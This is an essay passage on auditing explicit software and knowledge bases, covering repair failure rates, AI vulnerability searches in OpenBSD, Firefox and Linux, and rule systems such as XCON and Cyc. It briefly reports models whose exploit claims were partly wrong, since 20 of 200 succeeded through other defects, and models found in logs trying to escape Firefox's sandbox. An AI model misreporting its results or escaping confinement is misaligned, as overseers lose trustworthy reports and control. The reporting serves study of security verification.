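The software's size made matters worse. Barr reported that it had more than 10,000 global variables, which are pieces of data that any part of a program can change. To find out why one of them has a certain value, a reader may have to consider the whole program.

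The Toyota case therefore shows that an explicit system's behaviour can be traced only if the auditor has the source code, an accurate description of the hardware, and a record of what happened. AWS and Cloudflare had all three. Their engineers were also examining their own systems and had good reason to want the right answer quickly, whereas the experts in a lawsuit work for opposing sides.

### Repairs that fail

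Engineers who know the cause of a failure still have to fix it without breaking something else. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues sampled repairs to errors found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the repairs, depending on the system, were wrong in a way that affected users. Of these faulty repairs, 43% caused crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Repairs to concurrency errors, such as the race at AWS, went wrong 39% of the time. More than a quarter of the faulty repairs came from programmers who had never worked on the files involved.

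So roughly four out of five repairs worked, in systems that no individual understood completely. This is good evidence that people can correct explicit systems. If a bad repair simply leaves the defect in place until it causes another failure, programmers need an average of 1.17 to 1.32 attempts per defect. By Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, this raises a program's worst-case failure rate by only a sixth to a third. The formula leaves out repairs that add new defects, which an auditor who has approved a system also has to worry about.

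OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, shows how a repair can fail even when experts make it. Claude had found that strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code even when the administrator had excluded it, because OpenSSH processed a key before checking whether it allowed that type of key. The maintainers moved the check earlier and released version 10.5. Claude then found two ways around the new check, Help Net Security reports. A client could give a false type for its key, and the code that handles certificates could still reach the experimental code by another route. Version 10.6 closed both. The maintainers knew the code very well and knew the exact cause of the original flaw, but they also needed to know every other route to the experimental code.

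Language models now write many repairs, and they do worse on difficult ones. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six real vulnerabilities, in programs that included Linux and Chrome. The researchers wanted vulnerabilities too recent for the models to have seen the solutions in training. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author, explains in an interview with Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they chose only ones less than two months old. Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability, under varying conditions. The researchers threw out 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official repair, and analysed the remaining 6,080:

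| Result of the attempted repair | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

Nearly all of the last group left the old vulnerability exploitable. Only 2.3% of attempts fixed it but added a new one, and 2.2% did neither job, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

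More than a third of the repairs that fixed the vulnerability were fragile, meaning that they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. In one case, a program passed users' text to a component that could execute it as instructions. The models often filtered out certain characters instead of making the sound repair, which was to replace the component with one that had restricted powers. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet said that about 17% remained after his team set the fragile repairs aside.

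The laboratory could make the same mistake with its door if it responded to the endless circle by forbidding visitors to sign in their own hosts. Cara could no longer sign in Ben, so repeating the events of that Friday would not reproduce the problem. But Cara could sign in a new visitor, Dan, and Dan could sign in Ben, which makes a circle of three. A sound repair has to check the whole chain before accepting a sign-in.

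1Password's 54% and Yin's 15% to 24% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that models are two or three times worse than people. Yin and colleagues examined ordinary repairs that projects had accepted and released. 1Password judged first attempts, chose vulnerabilities whose repair required changes in several places, and kept the models to default settings and a limited budget. It acknowledges criticism that these limits may have held the models back.

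The study's most useful result for an auditor is that accurate explanations roughly doubled the models' success rate. When the researchers gave the models wrong information about the cause or the repair, 15% of attempts succeeded cleanly. When they gave only information they had verified, 31% did. Even then, more than two thirds of attempts failed or changed something they shouldn't have.

Each attempt cost between two and three dollars, so at a 26% success rate a clean repair cost around ten dollars to generate. Somebody then has to tell it apart from the three other attempts, and the researchers note that the difference is often subtle. Anthropic advised them to check repairs by running the changed program instead of inspecting the change, and to leave the final decision to people who know the code.

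## Whether a better reader could find every defect

Reviewers may miss defects because they read poorly, or because large programs contain errors that no amount of skilled reading will reveal. Something close to an experiment on this question took place in 2026, when language models became much better at reviewing code while most of the code in programs such as OpenBSD and Firefox stayed the same from month to month. If poor reading was the main problem, a much better reader should find many old defects and then begin to run out of them.

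### Better readers of the same code

Carlini and colleagues describe how Anthropic searched for software vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible vulnerability, runs the program to test it, and ends with either a reproducible failure or a statement that it found nothing. Each copy of the model concentrates on a different file, so that hundreds of copies don't all report the same defect. They start with the files that the model ranks as most likely to contain one. Finally, another copy reads the reports and discards those about defects that matter only in very unusual circumstances.

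A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They found the 27-year-old mistake in comparing byte numbers and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old mistake cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The model also found a defect in FFmpeg, a library that most services handling video rely on. In one common video format, each frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. The highest number a table entry can hold is 65,535, and the programmers used it to mean "no owner yet". This caused no trouble with real video, which has a handful of slices per frame. But FFmpeg didn't limit the number of slices, so in a frame with enough of them, one slice is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then can't distinguish that slice from "no owner yet" and can crash. The marker dates from 2003,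 and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

People and fuzzers had missed the defect ever since. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Fuzzers probably missed the defect because they look for inputs that reach new paths, and a frame with 60,000 slices mostly takes the same paths as a frame with six. A reader can find the problem without running the program by asking whether anything else could have the number 65,535.

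In an internal test that comes close to a controlled comparison, Anthropic ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from one to five. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, caused around 250 crashes in the two mildest grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two mildest grades and ten in the most severe. Both models worked on the same code, so the difference came from the models.

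However, these models can test code as well as read it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had tried using older models to look for vulnerabilities by reading alone, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement since then partly to better models and partly to better ways of using them, above all letting a model write and run tests for the defects it suspects. Code reviewers at Chromium OS usually had no such test when they spotted a doubtful line.

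### Candidates and confirmed defects

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Anthropic had hired six security firms to check its findings. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates and confirmed 1,726 of them, or 90.8%. The article attributes all the candidates to 281 projects, but Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000. A passage quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shows that 281 is the number of projects that had received reports.

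The 1,900 were probably not a random sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the progress report published that day, gives results for 1,752 candidates that the model had rated high or critical in severity. So about nine in ten of the checked candidates came from a group that made up only 27% of all candidates. If half of the unchecked candidates were real, 53% of all candidates would be real.

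Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count, which had grown considerably by November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Upheld as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The firms upheld 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November, but this figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the project is unlikely to fix. The later counts also include findings from other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because many of the reported findings turned out to duplicate Anthropic's own.

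Outsiders have doubted these figures. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's withholding the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its published list of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 repaired vulnerabilities but the list showed only 202, fewer than the 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the download tool curl. Of five findings Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

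Five reports from one project are too few to compare with thousands, but the type of defect probably matters too. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. A standard tool stops a program when it misuses memory, so nobody has to judge whether the report is right. All 112 bugs that Anthropic had sent to Firefox from an earlier search were real. No such tool detects the error when the laboratory's door admits Cara after Ana's suspension. Claude has found some defects of that sort, including a way past the login of a chat program, but a person has to confirm them by working out what the program is supposed to do.

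### Why the severity ratings failed

The model also rated how serious each defect was. By April, outside experts had agreed exactly with 89% of its ratings in 198 reports. But by May, the firms had confirmed as high or critical only 1,094 of the 1,752 vulnerabilities that the model had rated that way. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) had rated by the time of Garrity's article, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades and the maintainers put 51.3% there.

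Help Net Security describes 27 published vulnerabilities that have both a rating from Mythos and a later one. Mythos rated eight of them critical, and one of those eight ratings held. Overall, 14 of the 27 ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. Mythos gave the top rating to a defect in Temporal, a program that manages long-running jobs, because it let one customer interfere with another's work. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A defect in MinIO, a file-storage server, fell from critical to medium for similar reasons.

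Establishing either fact requires knowing who normally holds those credentials and what else protects them, which depends on how people install and use the program, not on what the code does when it runs. The laboratory's endless circle is another example. The same eight lines that jam the lock are a nuisance if a guard with a key stands beside the door, but they could kill someone if the door is the only way out in a fire.

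A better reader of source code would therefore make the same mistake. A reader who also had the installation guides, access policies and floor plan might avoid it, but those documents are rarely complete, and nobody can run them to check a suspected defect, as the model did with the code.

### Too few people to check

When a search produces thousands of findings, how many defects get fixed depends on how many people can check them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to write fixes, which took two weeks on average for a serious bug. Others asked for unchecked findings. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to projects without an outside check.

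The queue also leads to wasted work. Garrity found 18 vulnerabilities that projects had already repaired when Anthropic reported them. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, says that a firm called AISLE had found and repaired one of them, in OpenSSL, well before Anthropic reported it.

People can't simply leave the checking to another program, because a result that looks like a success may still be wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes an early run in which OpenAI's models claimed to have exploited 200 specific defects. Human reviewers found that 20 of the attempts had succeeded through some other defect. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check, but its researchers still review every finding before it goes to the kernel's maintainers.

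Mozilla was in a better position than most to fix bugs, because it was repairing its own program and had enough people. It usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, with more than 100 people contributing code.

### "The defects are finite"

That surge followed two searches. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. One had been in the browser for 20 years, and another involved a table with more than 65,535 rows, a number too big for the space the programmers had set aside to store it.

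Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find all of them. The company's security staff had found no kind of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't, and nothing in the model's results that an excellent human researcher couldn't have found. Firefox is complex, they wrote, but not arbitrarily so, because programmers built it in modules so that people could reason about it. They therefore didn't expect future models to find defects beyond human understanding.

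The argument matters for security because an attacker needs only one defect and can spend months looking for it. A browser's makers have never had the resources to search all of its code that thoroughly. If a machine can find everything a patient expert can, at little expense, the attacker's advantage shrinks.

Any program of fixed size has a finite number of defects, so the important part of the claim is that people can find them all. Mozilla's evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Its staff could understand every defect they examined, but a model had found and explained each one to them. Defects that neither people nor current models can recognise would not appear in the sample, however many there were. The argument from modules is better because it gives a reason why such defects should be rare. But the OpenBSD mistake arose where two pieces of code met, and dividing code into modules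 doesn't prevent that kind of error.

Mozilla also added two qualifications. It warned in a footnote that codebases may outgrow human understanding as AI writes more of them, and that the number of complicated bugs could then grow as fast as the ability to find them. Two weeks later, in its longer article on the search, it acknowledged, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox".

The same article describes a case where Mozilla didn't need to find every defect. Outside researchers had several times altered certain objects that privileged code relied on, which let them escape the part of the browser that confines web pages. Mozilla made these objects unchangeable by default. It later found in its logs many attempts by models to escape the same way, which the change had stopped.

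### Firefox after the spring

If Mozilla was right, later searches should have found fewer defects. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high severity. Mozilla's team reported 102, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*.

These numbers are hard to compare with earlier ones because Mozilla changed how it counts. It used to group memory errors found by its own staff and give each group a single public identifier. Three of these identifiers in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Tamindir reports that each bug now gets its own identifier, so the number of identifiers would have jumped even if nothing else had changed. The number of individual bugs found by Mozilla itself fell from 316 in April to 102 in October. That drop may not be progress, because Mozilla has published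 a major version every two weeks since September, which leaves less time for repairs to accumulate between versions.

In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had trained to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers might use them and help repair them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla rated high severity. According to Clubic, it also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of OpenAI's findings by early November, some of them in Firefox 159. The 81 therefore probably overlap with the 41 in that release.

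Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer who co-wrote the article on the spring search, said Firefox had gone through "further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models" before this. So half a year of searching with models, by the people who know the browser best, had not found all its serious defects. The total may still be finite, but the 81 defects show that a search can slow down because the reader has reached its limit, even when a better reader would find many more. The press reports don't give the defects' ages, so some may be in code written after the spring.

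### One run over the Linux kernel

OpenAI also used the model on the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run cost $1.2 million and found 948 vulnerabilities through which an ordinary user could gain full control of a machine. Some copies of the model first picked out the 7% of the kernel that mattered most. Others searched that part and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and a third group reproduced 1,724 of them. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 14,000 hours to read that 7%, which is 2.8 million of the kernel's 40 million lines.

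Clubic reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 defects with identical tools. If so, GPT-6 Cyber found almost six times as many in the same code, which would be the clearest evidence so far that the reader's ability had limited the number found. The figure needs confirming because Help Net Security gives 166 as the size of a sample of GPT-6 Cyber's own results, and one of the two outlets may have mixed up the numbers.

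The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* says 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, so other people or programs had already found 360. There are also some signs that the flood of reports is easing. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote on 8 November that "Fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports" and that this "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

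### Whether flaws run out

In 2004, long before language models could read code, the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was a good idea at all. Publishing a vulnerability helps attackers as well as defenders, because many users are slow to install the fix. Finding vulnerabilities is therefore worthwhile only if each discovery noticeably reduces the number left for attackers to find. Rescorla looked at how often people reported vulnerabilities in several operating systems as the systems aged, and could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for years. If it did, the searching was barely reducing the number left to find.

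Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of whether the security of the OpenBSD operating system improved with age. They looked at vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, and traced each one to the version that introduced it. About 62% were already present at the start of that period. There was strong statistical evidence that reports of these old vulnerabilities became rarer over time, but the decline was slow. The median old vulnerability took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

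This study is better evidence than Rescorla's because it separates old code from new, which excludes the vulnerabilities that programmers kept adding. But both studies measured only reports. A falling rate can mean that few defects remain, or that the searchers have found the ones they can see. The mistake in comparing byte numbers entered OpenBSD in 1998, so it was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, while the reports declined. A constant rate can also hide a shrinking number of defects if the tools improve just fast enough to make up for it. Firefox repairs jumped from about 25 a month to 423 mostly because the searchers had changed, not the quality of the code.

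### Estimating what nobody has found

A method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake avoids some of these difficulties. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Searches for defects can work the same way if two teams examine the same code without seeing each other's results.

Suppose team A finds 200 defects and team B finds 150, and 60 defects are on both lists. B found 60 of A's 200, which is 30%. If B's chance of finding a defect is the same whether or not A found it, then B found 30% of all the defects. Since B found 150, the total is

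150 / 0.30 = 500

The two teams found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different defects between them, which leaves an estimated 210 that neither has found. Chance alone could easily put the estimate 80 too high or too low. The calculation uses only the two lists and requires no measure of either team's skill.

It does need the assumption that A's finding a defect tells us nothing about B's chance of finding it. This fails when some defects are harder to see than others, for the same reason that made ten passes by human reviewers look too effective. Consider a program with 1,000 defects, most of them hard:

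| | Defects that exist | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Hard | 900 | 120 | 90 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

Within each row the teams are independent. A finds 80% of the easy defects and B finds 60%, so 48% are found by both. The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 500 defects with 210 unseen, when there are really 1,000 with 710 unseen. The easy defects appear on both lists and make the overlap look large, so it looks as though nearly all the program's defects have been found.

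The estimate can be too low by any amount, because another 5,000 defects that neither team could recognise would leave the three totals unchanged. The method therefore gives a rough minimum, and it estimates how many defects remain that readers like these could find. The estimate can also be far too high if A concentrates on the network code and B on graphics, because few defects will then be on both lists. Anthropic steers copies of its model toward different files for good practical reasons, but anyone comparing its results with another company's would have to allow for that.

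The kernel run allows a crude version of the calculation, with GPT-6 Cyber as B and everyone who had previously reported a defect in that part of the kernel as A. Of the 948 defects GPT-6 Cyber found, 360 were already known, which suggests that earlier searchers had found about 38% of the defects of this kind still in the code. The true share is probably lower because some defects are harder to find than others. A complete comparison would also need the known defects that GPT-6 Cyber missed.

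### Searching code that stands still

The companies' reports can't settle the question, because the code, the budget, the tools and the reader all changed between searches. An experiment could keep the first three constant. Researchers would run a model repeatedly over a frozen copy of a large program, with the same budget and tools each time, until further runs found almost nothing new. Then they would repeat the process with a better model that had not seen the earlier results.

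The key evidence is how many defects each new model finds after the previous one stops finding more. If four successive models add 300, 90, 25 and 6 defects, the supply is plausibly running out. If they add 300, 280, 310 and 290, the fact that a model stopped shows only that it had reached the limit of its ability. If Mozilla's claim is right, we should see the first pattern, at least in code that people wrote carefully. Several models from one company may share blind spots, so some searches should use fuzzers, other companies' models and people. All searchers should also report defects that others have found, because the estimate depends on the overlaps. Outside reviewers should check a random sample of candidates from every severity grade.

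Models learn from published text, so once the makers of the live version publish a repair, a later model may have read about the defect and only appear to find it. The researchers would probably need a program whose owner keeps its code and repairs private.

Even a pattern like 300, 90, 25, 6 would not show whether some defects escape every reader. After the searchers had finished with a module of a few thousand lines, a team could test this by writing a specification for the module and trying to prove that the code meets it, as Klein and colleagues did with seL4. Any defect the proof uncovered would be one that every reader had missed, and counting these defects would not require anyone to estimate how hard they were to see.

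## What carries over from source code to explicit knowledge bases

Codebases have supplied nearly all the evidence so far, but many people who hope for readable AI would rather build a knowledge base. Its elements are mostly claims, such as "copper conducts electricity", which changes the auditor's job:

| | Source code | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| One element alone | An instruction whose effect depends on what ran before it | A claim that somebody can judge true or false |
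| Order | Matters, and the programmer sets it | Doesn't matter in pure logic, but often does in working rule systems |
| Specification | Some programs have one | The world serves as one for each claim, but the conclusions rarely have one |
| Tests | Run a case and compare the output with the specification | Ask a question and compare the answer with an expert's |
| Modules | Functions that pass each other a few values | Groups of rules, though a rule may use any statement that shares its terms |
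| Error | A wrong action | A false claim, a missing claim or a wrong conclusion |

### Judging one statement at a time

An auditor can check the entry "copper conducts electricity" without reading the rest of the knowledge base, but judging a line of code such as `person = host[person]` requires reading the lines around it.

This advantage is bigger than it looks, because valid reasoning from true statements never leads to a false conclusion. If every statement in a store were true without exception and every term had a single meaning, an auditor who had checked the statements one by one could vouch for every conclusion, including those nobody had drawn yet. Checking the parts of a program one by one isn't enough to predict what it will do, as the OpenBSD crash showed, where each subtraction involved was correct.

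Statements are also easy to sample. If judges read 1,000 statements picked at random from a store of millions and find ten false ones, the share of false statements in the whole store is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Defect density can't give this kind of estimate, because it includes only the errors people happened to notice.

But real knowledge bases rarely meet the conditions. Many useful rules have exceptions, and some conclusions depend on the absence of a statement. For example, the laboratory's inference program treats anyone not on the suspended list as in good standing. If the office forgets to record Ana's suspension, every statement in the store is still true, but the door opens for her. An auditor who reads only the stored statements will not find this error.

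Small error rates matter more when chains of reasoning are long. If 1% of statements are false and a conclusion depends on twenty statements chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the twenty is false is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The twenty statements may come from twenty different authors who never thought about the conclusion.

It can also be hard to say what the right conclusion is. A programmer who tests a sorting function knows what it should return, but nobody has written down everything that a common-sense knowledge base should conclude. Some errors, though, are obvious once somebody looks. SNOMED CT is a medical vocabulary with hundreds of thousands of concepts, which a program classifies by reasoning from their definitions. In 2011 Alan Rector and colleagues reported that this reasoning had placed some structures in the foot inside the pelvis, which nobody would have entered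 as a fact.

### A rule with two names

Judging a claim by itself also requires knowing what its words stand for. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like `UNDERSTAND`, which he called "wishful mnemonics", and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did. He suggested that a researcher who had written a loop called `UNDERSTAND` rename it `G0034` and see whether anybody could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

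Suppose the laboratory's knowledge base contains the first of these rules. The second is the same rule under a neutral name:

```
understands_hazards(person)  if  signed(person, safety_form)
g0034(person)                if  signed(person, safety_form)
```

An inference program treats the two rules identically. Once Cara has signed the form, the first rule yields a statement that seems to describe what she knows, while the second yields one that obviously records only a signature. Suppose a colleague then adds a rule that anybody who understands the hazards may use the lasers alone. The new rule looks sensible when written with `understands_hazards`. If it used `g0034` instead, the colleague would have to look up the definition and would see that it mentions only a form.

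Wentworth's relabelling argument extends the same point to whole diagrams, and the remedy for an auditor is similar. A judge who is asked whether "Cara understands the hazards" is true should find out what Cara knows, not whether the store contains her signature. Checking a fact like the conductivity of copper takes a minute. But if a claim uses a term that exists only inside the system, there may be nothing outside to compare it with, and then the claim can't be judged on its own.

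### XCON

XCON, originally called R1, is one of the best-documented large rule systems. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, used it to process orders for its VAX computers. Customers could order many combinations of parts, and some orders lacked essential components or combined parts that didn't work together. XCON added whatever was missing and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. A typical order had about 90 components.

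John McDermott, a different McDermott, built the first version at Carnegie Mellon University. In McDermott (1980), in *R1*, he reports extracting 480 rules from DEC's experts and claims that, in a system built this way, the job of refining and extending its knowledge "is quite easy". The rule base then grew as follows:

| Date | Rules, approximately |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| End of 1980 | 850 |
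| 1982 | 2,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The first four figures come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which draws on a review of the system's first four years that Judith Bachant and McDermott published in 1984. The last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), which reports that about half of the rules changed every year and that XCON, though it performed satisfactorily, was becoming harder to change. Half of 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about twelve every working day.

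Few of those changes may have been corrections, because DEC kept altering its products. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the system changed each year. A rule about a cabinet becomes false when DEC redesigns the cabinet, even if nobody has edited the rule. This much rewriting is normal for software. Google's 15 million changed lines a week in 2014 came to about 39% of its codebase in a year, though some of those lines must have changed more than once.

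Other rules filled gaps in what the experts had said at the start. In *Expert Systems* (1986), Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik break down 2,500 rules that DEC added after the first prototype. About 35% dealt with new types of computer and 15% extended the task, for example to planning cable layouts. The other half refined knowledge of the original job. According to KubeDojo, the experts often couldn't state an exception until they saw a diagram that violated it, so the developers learned about missing rules from wrong output. In 1984, Bachant and McDermott saw no more reason than at the beginning to think that the system had all the knowledge it needed.

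### Why readable rules became hard to change

McDermott reports that several of R1's rules fitted the situation at almost every step. Usually it made no difference which one the inference program used, but the system relied heavily on one tie-breaking principle. If one rule matched all the data that another matched, and more, the program chose the more specific one.

In a simplified example based on the parts McDermott describes, one rule says that when the task is to place a circuit module and the box has a free slot, the module goes in that slot. A maintainer later adds a rule with the same conditions plus one more, that the cabinet's panels are full. Because some modules need panel space, the new rule picks a different module. The old rule then no longer applies when the panels are full, even for modules that need no panel space, although nobody edited it and neither rule mentions the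 other.

The lender's list of 400 rules had the same problem, but the reader could see which rules came first. In R1, a reader has to search the whole rule base for more specific rules. Its 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, although the two rules in most pairs belong to different stages of the job, and a program could do much of the searching.

Dividing the task into stages reintroduces an order of execution. Of McDermott's 480 original rules, 96 existed to start a subtask. The University of Auckland reproduces one of XCON's later rules in approximate English. The rule's first condition is that the current step involves mounting options in containers, which, according to the accompanying comment, identifies the group of rules that can apply at that point. Such a condition controls when a rule can apply, as a statement's position does in a program, rather than describing computers.

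Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes how DEC gave the job of maintaining XCON to a group made up mostly of engineers who weren't experts in AI. The group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain a system of roughly 1,000 rules. DEC later trained people with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. People who could presumably follow any single rule still needed months to learn how the rules worked together.

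NASA had a similar problem with a rule-based program that turned astronomers' proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope into detailed parameters for scheduling. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes how the people who took over the program from its author measured coupling, the extent to which the program's rules depended on each other. Programmers apply the same measure to code.

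DEC also turned to software engineering for a remedy. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator That Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that the company's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the developers divided the rules into modules in which maintainers could specialise. DEC rewrote the system in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

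Despite these problems, Bobrow and colleagues report that XCON configured more than 97% of the orders for VAX-11 computers, more accurately than people had. The 97% is the share of orders it could handle, not the share it got right. They also report that DEC had already tried three times to automate the job with conventional programs, and that those attempts failed partly because the programs' structure made it hard to see how the pieces interacted. This is rare evidence that written rules are easier to work with than ordinary code, but it comes from one company and one task. The XCON team could also learn from the earlier failures, and DEC put more than 50 person-years into developing the system after the prototype.

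XCON therefore behaved much like a codebase. The company had a strong reason to keep the rules readable and could check each one against the hardware, but it still needed specialists, modules and a rewrite within a decade.

### Contradictions in separate rooms

Cyc is a harder case because it isn't limited to one domain. Lenat and Marcus defend it as a system that can trace its reasoning back to recorded facts. According to an essay on neonvagabond.xyz, it contains about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Reading those statements at one minute each would take one person 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

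A store that large will contain contradictions, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction makes it useless, because any statement can then be proved from it. Suppose the store contains both "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked". The first implies that either the door is locked or the moon is made of cheese. Combined with the second, this proves that the moon is made of cheese.

Cyc's developers first hoped to keep the whole knowledge base consistent, then gave that up and divided it into contexts, which they call microtheories. Every statement belongs to a context. Dracula is a vampire in the context of Bram Stoker's novel, but vampires do not exist in the context of everyday biology. Contexts can inherit statements from more general ones, so the novel's context can still use the fact that people who fall from a great height get hurt. Only statements visible from the same context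 have to agree.

Contexts work well for fiction, but they make statements harder to judge by themselves, because a claim is true or false relative to a context. They also create a new type of error. Suppose the laboratory's knowledge base has one context for normal days, in which the fire exit is locked at night, and another for fire drills, in which it is open. Somebody who plans an evacuation from the first context reasons validly from true statements to the wrong answer. Nothing flags a contradiction, because the contexts exist to keep the two statements apart.

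Outsiders have had little chance to find out how often such things happen. Marcus and Ernest Davis reported in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limits. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, released a free version called OpenCyc until 2017, but it contained mostly the classification of concepts and few of the rules used for reasoning. An outsider could check whether OpenCyc's statements about dogs were true, but not what the full system would conclude about dogs. Most people have had no more access to Cyc than to any other proprietary program, even though its statements are all explicit.

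### Seventy pages of chemistry

Cyc did take part in one open comparison. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) describe the pilot of Project Halo, a six-month effort to test how well systems could reason from written knowledge. Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise and a team led by SRI International each encoded about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Their systems then had to answer 100 unseen questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam for American high-school students, and explain each answer in English.

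The encoding cost about $10,000 per page, so a thousand-page textbook would have cost around $10 million. The best system scored the equivalent of roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, which many colleges accept as a pass.

Chemists graded each answer separately for correctness and for its explanation. They liked Cycorp's explanations least. Cycorp's system translated its chain of inferences into English automatically, and the graders found the results long, repetitive and hard to follow. The other teams had written explanatory text in advance and attached it to their rules, so their explanations sounded more like a chemist's.

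Exam graders are right to prefer explanations that a person wrote to accompany the rules, but it is less clear that an auditor should. Like a comment in code, such text can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when somebody changes the rule and forgets to update the text. An automatic translation follows the inference more closely, but a reader may give up before the end. The trace is available in both cases, but a chemist may not want to read a complete trace, even of a high-school chemistry problem.

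Halo's chemistry had a specification of sorts, since examiners agree on the right answer to a question about acids. Most of Cyc's contents have no agreed answers to check against. More than twenty years after Halo, over 50 researchers discussed at a workshop what kind of knowledge resource AI needs most, and Oltramari, Paritosh and colleagues (2025) still describe the lack of verifiable, general-purpose knowledge sources as a critical deficiency.

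### Programs that machines write about the world

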